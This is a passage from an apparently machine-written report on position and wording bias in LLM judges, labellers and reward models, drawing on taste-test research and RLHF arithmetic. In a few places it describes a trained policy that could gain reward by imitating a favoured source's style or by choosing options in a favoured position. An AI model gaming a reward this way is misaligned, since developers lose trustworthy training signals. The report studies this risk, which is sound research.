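| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

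Asking both questions on a single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. When people went through the whole batch twice, once for each question, each label was more common if its question came first. Tiredness could explain this difference, since the second round began after as many as 50 tweets.

The pattern may not hold for other tasks. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, people called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, but only 34% to 35% when each label had its own screen. This effect is in the opposite direction, so a developer can't rely on a correction taken from a published result.

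Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT models, which are small language models often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. The models learned some of the differences between the sets of labels. On tweets they had not seen, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at identifying offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others (averaging the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets). Their predictions also agreed less with those of the other models (0.68 to 0.75 on a scale like kappa's) than the other models' predictions agreed with each other (0.86 to 0.90).

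For hate speech, the single-screen models did not differ from the others in this way. Models also did no better when tested on labels from the layout they had trained on, although they would have if each had mainly learned patterns specific to its layout. The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels from all five layouts combined, four of which used separate screens, so a model trained on single-screen labels could score lower simply because its layout was in the minority.

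### What carries over from taste tests to rubrics

Organisers of consumer taste tests usually ask how much people like a product overall before asking about its sweetness, texture or aroma. Someone who has just answered three questions about sweetness may give it more weight than they would at home. This order works best for the first sample, because from the second one onwards the taster knows which questions are coming.

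Tasters may also get a list of words and tick those that describe the sample. Words near the top tend to get more ticks, probably because tasters settle for good enough answers instead of considering every option, which survey researchers call satisficing. Organisers vary the order of the list between tasters so that the same words aren't always near the top, and they can use a Williams square to choose the orders.

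Rotation transfers directly to rubrics for LLM judges, where a handful of random orders gives most of the benefit. The problem with tick lists seems to transfer too, since Kern and colleagues' single screen was a tick list and drew the fewest labels. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion makes it harder to skip one. An LLM judge can answer each question in a separate call, which Zhang and colleagues found more accurate in most settings than putting the whole list in one prompt.

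Whether to ask for the overall verdict first depends on what the developer wants to know. Taste tests are meant to measure how much people would like a food without a questionnaire. A developer who wants to predict users' preferences has the same goal, so the overall question should come before the criteria, or in a separate call that never mentions them. But many rubrics are meant to define a good answer. A judge of medical advice should consider accuracy before giving a verdict, so asking about the criteria first is part of the method and not a source of bias.

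### Why no wording is neutral

Position bias has a neutral baseline because the two display orders are the reverse of each other, so averaging their log-odds cancels the order term. The order of criteria or score options works similarly, since each item can appear equally often in each of a fixed set of positions.

Wordings don't come in mirror-image pairs. Suppose a tweet has an underlying log-odds q of being called offensive, and wording or layout w shifts it by f_w. The observed log-odds are

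q + f_w,

and averaging over several versions gives q plus the average of their shifts. Nothing makes those shifts add up to zero. Adding 0.3 to q for every tweet and subtracting 0.3 from every f_w would predict exactly the same labels, so collecting more labels can't reveal where zero is.

In Kern and colleagues' study, people called an average of 56.5% of the tweets offensive across all five layouts. Without the two layouts that used two screens per tweet, the average is 55.0%. Neither figure is the true share, and adding a sixth layout would change the average again.

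Small models make more mistakes when asked which option is "worse" than when asked which is "better", so averaging their answers to the two questions adds those mistakes to the result, even though the questions are opposites.

Comparing responses avoids part of the problem. If a stricter wording, or telling the judge that every text is a revision, lowers all the scores by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But a wording that emphasises clarity can favour one response while a wording that emphasises detail favours the other. Averaging the results of these two wordings gives a combined measure of clarity and detail, which is different from measuring either one.

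Averaging over wordings still makes results more stable, because a verdict depends less on the quirks of one sentence. Subasic and colleagues found that a selective version, which doesn't run every wording on every item, gave 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings at about twice the cost of one prompt instead of five times. However, someone has to decide which wordings ask the intended question.

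## When an answer is unstable, is there a preference to measure?

There is often a preference behind an unstable answer, but a single answer can't show it. Someone whose answer changes with the presentation may have a preference that the procedure sometimes overrides, or may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Researchers can partly separate these cases by asking again, offering a "no preference" option, and presenting two identical items.

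### A biased procedure or no preference

Adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a real preference lies behind the unstable answers, and some evidence from LLM judges supports this. Zarei and colleagues took sets of three summaries of the same article and examined those where a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Random picks would produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in a quarter of these sets. No judge produced cycles in more than 1.7% of them. The verdicts that don't change with order therefore form a coherent ranking, although in the worst case only 117 of 800 sets had consistent verdicts for all three pairs. A judge can also be accurate despite a strong order bias. In the test with true and false statements, Claude Opus 4.8 found all the best answers while heavily favouring the first slot.

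The case for "no preference" comes mainly from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Answers change a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Psychologists have also found that people may choose A over B and then rate B higher, which would not happen if they had a settled ranking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and argue that developers often train on answers that don't reflect a real preference.

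An order term can correct for a bias towards one position, but it can't recover a preference that never existed. Suppose each response in a pair gets 50% of the votes after counterbalancing. The vote count would be the same whether the labellers found the responses equally good, split into two groups that strongly disagreed, or had no view.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

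- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. Developers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the labeller forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different view.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a labeller misreading the response. Developers should fix the task or screen the labellers.
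- A genuine preference reflects the labeller's own values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. It is suitable for training.

To find out which type a label is, a researcher can repeat the item later, reword it, swap the display order, or compare the answer with the same person's answers to related items. The first three checks would not detect a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because that labeller answers consistently even though they are answering a different question from the others.

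Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median labeller had conflicts on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

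In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the same person had scored exactly the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified these by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
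| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the researchers used it to test wording instead, with three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

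The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### How much these figures show

The greeting that scored both 10 and 100 is hard to explain as a preference. How common such labels are is much less clear.

The 15-point threshold is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this large enough to rule out ordinary noise, but if the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation. Some of the 136 conflicts they found in PRISM may also be reasonable. The two responses were identical in only 65 of them, and it is not inconsistent to give different scores to different replies to the same prompt.

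The 56.4% figure also needs care because only 19.9% of the 683 similar pairs in PRISM conflicted overall. Both numbers can be right only if the more inconsistent half of the labellers supplied at most about 35% of the pairs, so some of their individual rates may be based on very few pairs.

The researchers classified the 44 cases partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in the non-attitude group. This link between content and type follows largely from how they coded the cases, though they present it as support for the taxonomy. They also examined only conflicting scores, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of conflicts, not of all labels.

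Single scores may be less stable than comparisons. Someone might give a greeting 50 one day because it is ordinary and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it, yet prefer it to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual responses can be more direct than answering the survey questions used in much of the older research. Their PRISM analysis doesn't test whether people's comparisons are equally unstable.

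The wording results show two patterns. For the reactor prompts, the average score fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording, and 24.2% of people changed their score by more than 30 points. A shared framing effect explains at least part of that. For two questions about security research, 22.2% changed by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. People must have moved in opposite directions, which fits unstable individual views better than a bias that affects everyone alike. In the third pair, about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% changed that much. With just three pairs, the 16.7% average depends heavily on which prompts the researchers used.

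A consistency filter would keep a labeller who gives every prompt 100. Harsh raters score near the top of the scale, where they have less room to vary, so removing inconsistent labellers may partly mean removing lenient ones. Dropping labellers at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

### Could a better statistical model solve this?

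One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers already have the tools they need. A Bradley–Terry model can include terms for individual labellers and items, and an unstable answer can count as a weak preference. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, training on a mild preference for A is reasonable.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that a non-attitude contains no preference, not even a weak one. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards lower harm ratings instead of cancelling out. The second argument is less convincing, because a model can include a term for such a lean, just as it can include an order term for position bias. A model can even include a group of people who guess, but it can't identify them from one answer per person.

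Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, with the display order balanced. Perhaps 40% always choose A and the other 60% guess. Or perhaps everyone leans towards A and chooses it 70% of the time. If people don't remember their earlier answer, a second round distinguishes the two:

| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% always choose A, 60% guess | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 49% | 9% | 42% |

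So richer models can work, but only if someone collects the repeated answers they need.

Product testers have used repeated choices for decades. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares two single-session methods. In the first, people compare the same two products four times. In the second, they take two triangle tests, picking the odd sample out of three, and then make one paired comparison. The triangle tests help show whether people can tell the products apart, since those who can't are choosing by chance.

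An article in the trade magazine Quirk's recommends removing inconsistent preferences from the results. It reports that 60% to 80% of people in repeat-pair tests often can't discriminate between the products, and that repeating the pair revealed 13 extra significant differences across 119 tests. But a guesser gives the same answer twice half the time. If 60% of people guess, removing everyone who switched would leave 70% of the sample, and 43% of those would be guessers. After four comparisons, one guesser in eight would have made the same choice every time, and guessers would make up about 16% of those who remained.

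### Choosing between identical samples

In an identical-pair test, people compare two samples of the same product and say which they prefer. Jeon, Kim, O'Mahony and colleagues gave such tests to over 2,000 consumers for *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003). With potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference", and the other 70% or so said they preferred one of the two identical samples.

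Moving the "no preference" option on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but offering more than one version of it did. With two or three versions, up to about 60% of people chose one of them. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that a majority of consumers reported false preferences between identical samples of potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Asking people to rate each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the researchers attributed to its small number of categories. Two samples are more likely to get the same rating when there are few categories, so the extra ties don't show that people judged more carefully.

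The question itself seems to cause many false preferences, because asking which sample someone prefers implies that the samples differ. Researchers call such hints demand characteristics. In earlier tests, often only 20% to 35% of people answered "no preference" when given an identical pair. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) changed the instructions and questions to reverse the hint, and 80% to 90% answered "no preference". Most people can evidently report having no preference if the task doesn't discourage it. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that tasks can produce answers that don't reflect any preference.

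However, people who pick one of two identical samples aren't always guessing. Sensations vary from one bite to the next, and the first sample has an advantage, so a person may really have enjoyed one sample more. The preference is real at that moment, but the maker learns nothing about the product from it.

### Using identical pairs as a baseline

Because so many people express false preferences, results for a real pair need a baseline. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes two uses for identical pairs. Researchers can screen out people who don't answer "no preference" for the identical pair, or they can keep everyone and test whether answers for the real pair differ from those for the identical one.

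Suppose that 35% of people choose each of two identical samples and 30% have no preference. Here are two possible results for real products:

| | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Products 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Products 2 | 45% | 10% | 45% |

A and B tie in both cases, but the results mean different things. The answers for Products 1 give no sign that anyone noticed a difference. For Products 2, far fewer people chose "no preference" than with identical samples, which suggests that many could tell A from B. Roughly equal numbers preferred each. A forced choice would have given 50–50 both times, hiding the difference between the two results.

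Daniel and John Ennis proposed in 2012 that researchers establish an identicality norm, the usual share of false preferences, for each product category. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test proposed with this norm gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. The paper also identified two tests that work better at ordinary sample sizes.

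The problem arises because the norm is itself an estimate. Suppose 100 people judge an identical pair, another 100 judge a real pair, and the true share giving each answer is the same for both pairs. A standard chi-squared test at the 5% level that treats the first group's observed shares as exact will find a difference about 22% of the time. If 1,000 people judged the identical pair, the rate would be about 7%.

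Thurstone's model can also use identical pairs. If D is the difference a person feels between the samples, they answer

- "A" if D is above τ,
- "B" if D is below −τ,
- "no preference" if D is between the two.

The threshold τ describes how readily people state a preference, and the average of D describes how much they prefer A. The *2-AC Discrimination and Preference Protocol* in the statistics package sensR estimates both from the three response counts. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2‐Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) extends the model to real and identical pairs together.

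For example, if D varies with a standard deviation of 1 and 30% of people report no preference between identical samples, τ is about 0.39. If people on average prefer product A by 0.5, the model predicts 54.6% for A, 18.8% for B and 26.6% for no preference. The model can't produce the result for Products 2 with the same threshold, because an even split requires an average difference of zero, and the model then predicts 30% with no preference. This mismatch suggests that the population contains groups with opposite tastes.

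Developers who need a single winner must decide what to do with the "no preference" answers. If 45 people choose A, 35 choose B and 20 have no preference, splitting the 20 evenly gives A 55%. Dropping them gives A 56%. Splitting them in proportion to the other votes also gives 56%, but makes the sample look larger than the number of people who stated a preference. A separate Quirk's article on these methods recommends analysing all three outcomes instead.

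### Letting LLM judges call a tie

Zarei and colleagues also ran their swap test with "equal" as a permitted answer. A tie in both orders is then a stable verdict. A tie in only one order is another form of inconsistency, because the judge has changed its mind about whether there is a difference. The table separates them:

| Judge and layout | Reversals, forced choice | Reversals, "equal" allowed | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
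|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
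| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% |

Reversals fell in seven of the eight settings, but in six settings reversals and one-order ties together exceeded the original reversal rate. A study that counted only reversals would have missed this and reported an improvement.

DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", yet with the article first its reversals rose by nearly 17 points. The new prompt increased how often it chose the first slot from 75.6% of verdicts to 84.5%. Adding an option can therefore change a judge's answers even if the judge doesn't use it.

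Ties in both orders seem to contain some information. GPT-5-mini answered "equal" in 25.8% of its verdicts with the article first. If those answers had fallen on pairs at random, about 7% of pairs would have been called equal in both orders, but 12.6% were. Across the three judges that used the "equal" option, the summaries in such pairs were also somewhat more alike than those in pairs where the judge named a winner both times.

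A judge's settings also affect how readily it calls a tie. On one set of pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "equal" 12.7% of the time with low reasoning effort, 5.8% with medium and 2.3% with high. This resembles a change in τ, since the summaries stayed the same.

Inconsistency fell most when judges first analysed each summary, then compared the two on four separate criteria with "equal" allowed. It was 44% to 65% lower than when they judged the criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option. However, the judges answered "equal" in both presentation orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge can rank summaries, because a judge that always answered "equal" would also be consistent.

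In comparisons where GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both presentation orders, it chose the same slot rather than the same summary 42% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. Even these verdicts therefore give little evidence of a preference. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, the figure was 7% to 21%, so most of their verdicts in such comparisons did depend on the summaries.

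A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell them apart. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses separately, two or more tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. But when GPT-5 compared a tied pair directly, it usually found the better response.

### Identical-pair tests on LLM judges

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Claude judges, when given two copies of the same plain answer, declared a tie every time in both orders. Order affected the verdicts only when one answer contained what looked like citations and the other didn't. The paper concludes that the citations triggered the position bias.

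The test rules out a judge that picks the same slot whatever it reads. But recognising two copies of a text is much easier than recognising that two different texts are equally good, so a judge could pass and still favour a slot when the answers differ slightly. The test is stricter for tasters, who can't check whether two potato chips are exactly the same.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measures how often five open-weight judges decline to pick a side. In 1,000 comparisons each, they declined 82% to 94% of the time with one prompting method and 71% to 84% with another. They never declined in a baseline format that required a choice, and Gemma split its picks 540 to 460 in that format. Someone who saw only those picks might have taken them for 1,000 preferences, but Gemma reported no difference in 937 of the comparisons when the format allowed it.

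Position can also create ties when a developer combines verdicts from both orders. A judge that always picks the first slot splits its votes evenly, and the resulting tie doesn't indicate whether the responses are equally good. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that ties favouring the first position were 10.97% of Qwen's votes and ties favouring the second were 0.97%. Adding a prompt clause that favoured the second position changed these shares to 4.17% and 3.06%.

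Repeating the question is a weaker check for LLM judges than for people. A person who gives the same answer weeks later probably has a settled view, unless they remember the first answer. A model with little randomness will repeat its answer to the same prompt, whatever the reason for that answer. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was very stable when Zarei and colleagues repeated their prompts but often reversed its verdict after a swap.

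## What do order-dependent judgments do to the models trained on them?

If display order is random, a judge's position bias mostly makes good and bad responses look closer in quality than they are. If one source's responses come first more often than another's, a bias toward the first response rewards the model for writing like that source. A reward model that compares two responses can also have its own position bias. The arithmetic behind these effects is simple, but few experiments have measured them in a finished model.

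### Random order shrinks the reward

Most reward models take a prompt and one response as input and return a score. The input doesn't include where the response appeared on the labeller's screen, so the reward model can't learn to favour a position. Labels that reflect position instead of quality act as noise, because similar responses win some comparisons and lose others for reasons that aren't in the text.

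In the earlier worked example, one response is better by 0.5 and the judge has an order term of 1.5. With random order, the better response wins 57.5% of the time instead of 62.2%, so a reward model that fits many such labels perfectly will learn a gap of 0.30. Collecting more labels reduces the random error around 0.30 but doesn't move the estimate towards 0.5.

Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward. In reinforcement learning, they usually add a penalty that keeps the model in training, called the policy, close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the standard formula for the ideal policy under such a penalty:

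π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, r(y) is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the better response's odds by e⁵, or about 148, while a gap of 0.30 multiplies them by about 20. Direct preference optimisation aims for the same ideal policy, so the shrinkage affects it the same way.

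Lowering λ to 0.06 would bring the factor back to about 148, but it would not undo the damage for every gap, because gaps shrink in different proportions. With an order term of 1.5, a gap of 0.5 keeps about 60% of its size and a gap of 3 keeps about 74%, so the lower λ would make the policy respond too strongly to large differences.

A bias that varies between tasks causes a bigger distortion. Suppose the judge has no order effect on code and an order term of 1.5 on essays. The reward model then learns the full gaps for code but only about 60% of the small gaps for essays. If both tasks share one λ, training unintentionally pushes the policy harder towards better code than towards better essays.

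### When one source comes first more often

Random order protects against a worse problem. Suppose two models write equally good responses, the judge's order term is 1.5, and model A's response comes first 75% of the time. A wins 81.8% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 18.2% of the others, which gives

0.75 × 0.818 + 0.25 × 0.182 = 65.9%.

The log-odds of 65.9% are 0.66. A reward model that fits these labels will treat A's responses as 0.66 better, and more labels will only make it more certain of this. The false gap depends on the order term and on how uneven the display is:

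| Order term | A first 60% of the time | A first 75% of the time | A always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1.50 |

The bottom row is realistic for some LLM judges. On this scale, the estimates by Zhang and colleagues correspond to order terms of about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A minus sign means that the judge favours the second slot. The top row may be closer to careful human labellers, for whom a moderate imbalance does little harm.

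Uneven ordering can also reverse a real difference. If A is better by 0.5 but comes first only 25% of the time, the same judge picks it in 42% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A's responses lower.

One model's responses can easily end up in the same position more often than another's. A developer who compares each new version of a model with the old one may always show the new version's response first, and NVIDIA thought that stronger models' responses might have appeared second more often in HelpSteer2-Preference. Nobody can detect the imbalance later if the developer keeps only the chosen and rejected responses and not the order in which they were shown.

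A reward model doesn't receive the name of the model that wrote a response, but it can learn to recognise that model's style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and 4,800 responses. They measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of individual language models.

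These correlations could come from labellers' tastes or from real differences in quality, and the study doesn't trace them to display order. But they make it plausible that when one source has an advantage in the comparisons, a reward model could learn to score its style higher. The policy could then earn reward by imitating that style, even on prompts that weren't in the comparisons.

### How optimisation enlarges a small shift

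A slight bias in the labels can greatly change what the trained model writes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue this for a different source of bias, proposing that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The three steps of their argument apply equally to a display imbalance.

Let f be the fraction of labels from people in the altered state, and let δ be the change in their probability of choosing the favoured kind of response. Across all labels, the probability shifts by f × δ. If 20% of labels come from stressed labellers and their probability shifts by 15 percentage points, the overall probability shifts by 3 points.

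The reward model then fits the shifted labels. If two responses would otherwise split the votes evenly, the favoured one now wins 53% of the time. The log-odds of 53% are 0.12, so the reward model learns a false gap of 0.12 between the two responses.

Finally, training the policy on this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1. Two responses that the starting model wrote equally often would then appear in a ratio of about 77 to 23, so a 3-point shift in the labels would become a 27-point shift in the output.

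The same calculation for the gap of 0.66 from uneven display gives a factor of about 700, which would nearly eliminate the other source's style. Real training would probably not go that far, because the formula describes a policy that has fully optimised a fixed reward. Developers often stop earlier, and a reward model trained on many kinds of pairs won't fit each one exactly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive all three steps from assumptions and measure none. Their values for f and δ are illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They also cite synthetic experiments in which a policy kept gaining reward from an imperfect reward model after its score from a larger reference model had begun to fall. Those experiments measured the general danger of optimising a flawed reward, but not any effect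 of tired labellers or display order.

Under this framework, even a large workforce can make correlated errors. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average less precise, but the shift of f × δ would be the same if everyone worked alone. A dataset that relies on one LLM judge is an extreme case, because every label comes from the same source of bias.

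According to the paper, the effect of random errors fades as the dataset grows if the errors are independent and centred on the true preference. Position bias doesn't quite meet that condition even when the order is random, because the better response loses more by coming second than it gains by coming first. The measured gap between the two responses therefore stays too small, even with more data.

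### Reward models that compare two responses

Some reward models read two responses together and choose the better one, much like an LLM judge. Developers usually build them from existing language models. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) warns that reward models built this way often have a strong position bias. The paper therefore adds a training penalty that grows when the model's judgments of the same pair in both orders are inconsistent.

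Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how much order matters for five such models on six benchmarks. One was their own system, Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another applies it. They ran each benchmark with its original display order, with every pair flipped, and with random flips, then took the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy:

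| Reward model | Average difference | Largest difference on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 points | 46.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 4.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

RRM-7B's accuracy differed most between the two fixed orders on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, where it was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. When the order was flipped at random, accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. If each fixed order always put the better response in the same slot, RRM-7B chose its favoured slot 75.8% of the time when the better response was there and 70.4% of the time when the worse one was. In that case, its verdicts depended far more on position than on content.

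A small difference in this table is weaker evidence. If the better response comes first in exactly half of a benchmark's pairs, a model that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders and shows no difference. Counting how often swapping the order reverses the verdict on a pair would avoid this problem.

The Rubric-ARM paper credits part of its low figure to shuffling the responses while training the judge. Shuffling is a sensible precaution, but the table can't isolate its effect because it compares different systems, not one system with and without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric system that learned from examples without reinforcement learning, was already nearly as stable.

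In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a judge for Chinese creative writing, using explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its first training examples. They gave Claude 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders, and trained the judge on both orderings of each pair.

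The new judge favoured the second text even though these examples were perfectly balanced. During the reinforcement learning that followed, which also used both orders equally often, the judge's average rate of choosing the first text moved towards 50%.

The rate at which the judge picked the first text still varied from batch to batch, so the researchers changed how much each correct verdict counted. If the judge picked the first text in 60% of a batch, a correct choice of the first text counted 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct choice of the second counted 1.2 times as much. This visibly reduced the variation, although a judge that picks the first text 50% of the time on average can still show order effects on individual pairs.

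A developer can also deal with the remaining bias when using the judge to train a policy. For reinforcement learning, Rubric-ARM compares each new response with a reference response in both orders, giving a reward of 1 for two wins, ½ for one and 0 for none. For direct preference optimisation, it keeps only pairs where the judge picks the same winner in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also compares each pair in both orders during reinforcement learning, but removes ties from training instead of giving them an intermediate reward.

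These choices change how strongly the policy learns. Averaging shrinks the gaps, while dropping inconsistent pairs can leave them unchanged or enlarge them by up to a factor of two. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving λ. Dropping pairs also removes many close comparisons, which become more common as a policy's responses grow more similar in quality.

### Position bias in reward models that score one response

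A reward model that reads a single response can't favour it for where it appears among other responses, but the model may still favour a position in a list within the prompt. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option between A, B, C and D. An unbiased model would identify the correct answer equally often in every position.

Accuracy varied with position in all five models. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for an older model based on DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the newer ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation was 15.0 points for the DeBERTa model and 5.3 or less for the others. The older model favoured the last option, while the newer ones favoured the first over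 the last.

The bias also appeared when the options were part of an ordinary sentence, such as "The answer is either …", and the response contained only the answer. The accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, differed by 24.3 points on the mathematics problems depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On another benchmark, BigBench, its accuracy did not differ.

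Researchers can remove some of this bias without retraining. Fein and colleagues compared each model's internal values for responses that chose options in different positions, then subtracted the directions along which those values differed. This cut the DeBERTa model's standard deviation on the mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged, at 7.7. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

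The bias concerns the order of options within a question, so biased preference labels may not be its cause. It still matters for training because a policy could earn reward by choosing the option in the favoured position. Fein and colleagues did not train policies to test this.

### Training judges to give the same verdict in both orders

A developer who knows the correct answers can train a judge to resist changes in the order of the responses. *J1* (2025) describes a reward that the judge earns only if it chooses the better response in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response earns no reward, and neither does one that consistently picks the worse response.

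*J4R* (2025) changes how the training algorithm compares the judge's verdicts. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several verdicts for one prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If each group contains only one order of the responses, a judge that always picks the first response will be right every time in some groups and wrong every time in others. Every verdict then earns exactly its group's average, and the judge learns nothing. J4R puts both orders into the same group, so this judge's correct verdicts earn more than the average and are reinforced. The paper reports that this improves both consistency and accuracy.

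Removing position bias should improve accuracy somewhat. In the worked example, removing only the order term of 1.5 raises the judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 62.2%. For a pair with a gap of 2, accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%.

A common way of scoring judges makes the improvement from training look larger than it is. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order, with independent errors, has a consistent accuracy of 64%. If training made it give the same verdict in both orders while still being right on 80% of pairs, its consistent accuracy would rise to 80% with no gain in ordinary accuracy. Reporting both measures shows whether a judge has become more accurate or only more consistent.

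A judge can also become consistent for a bad reason. For example, one that always picks the longer response will never change its verdict after a swap. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) describe a model they trained at Google DeepMind to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging pairs of arguments. On outside tests of moral judgment, the trained model became more decisive and no longer changed its answer when the options were reordered, but it was still vulnerable to reframed questions and still tended to agree with the user. The researchers conclude that training can make answers consistent under reordering without improving the moral judgment behind them.

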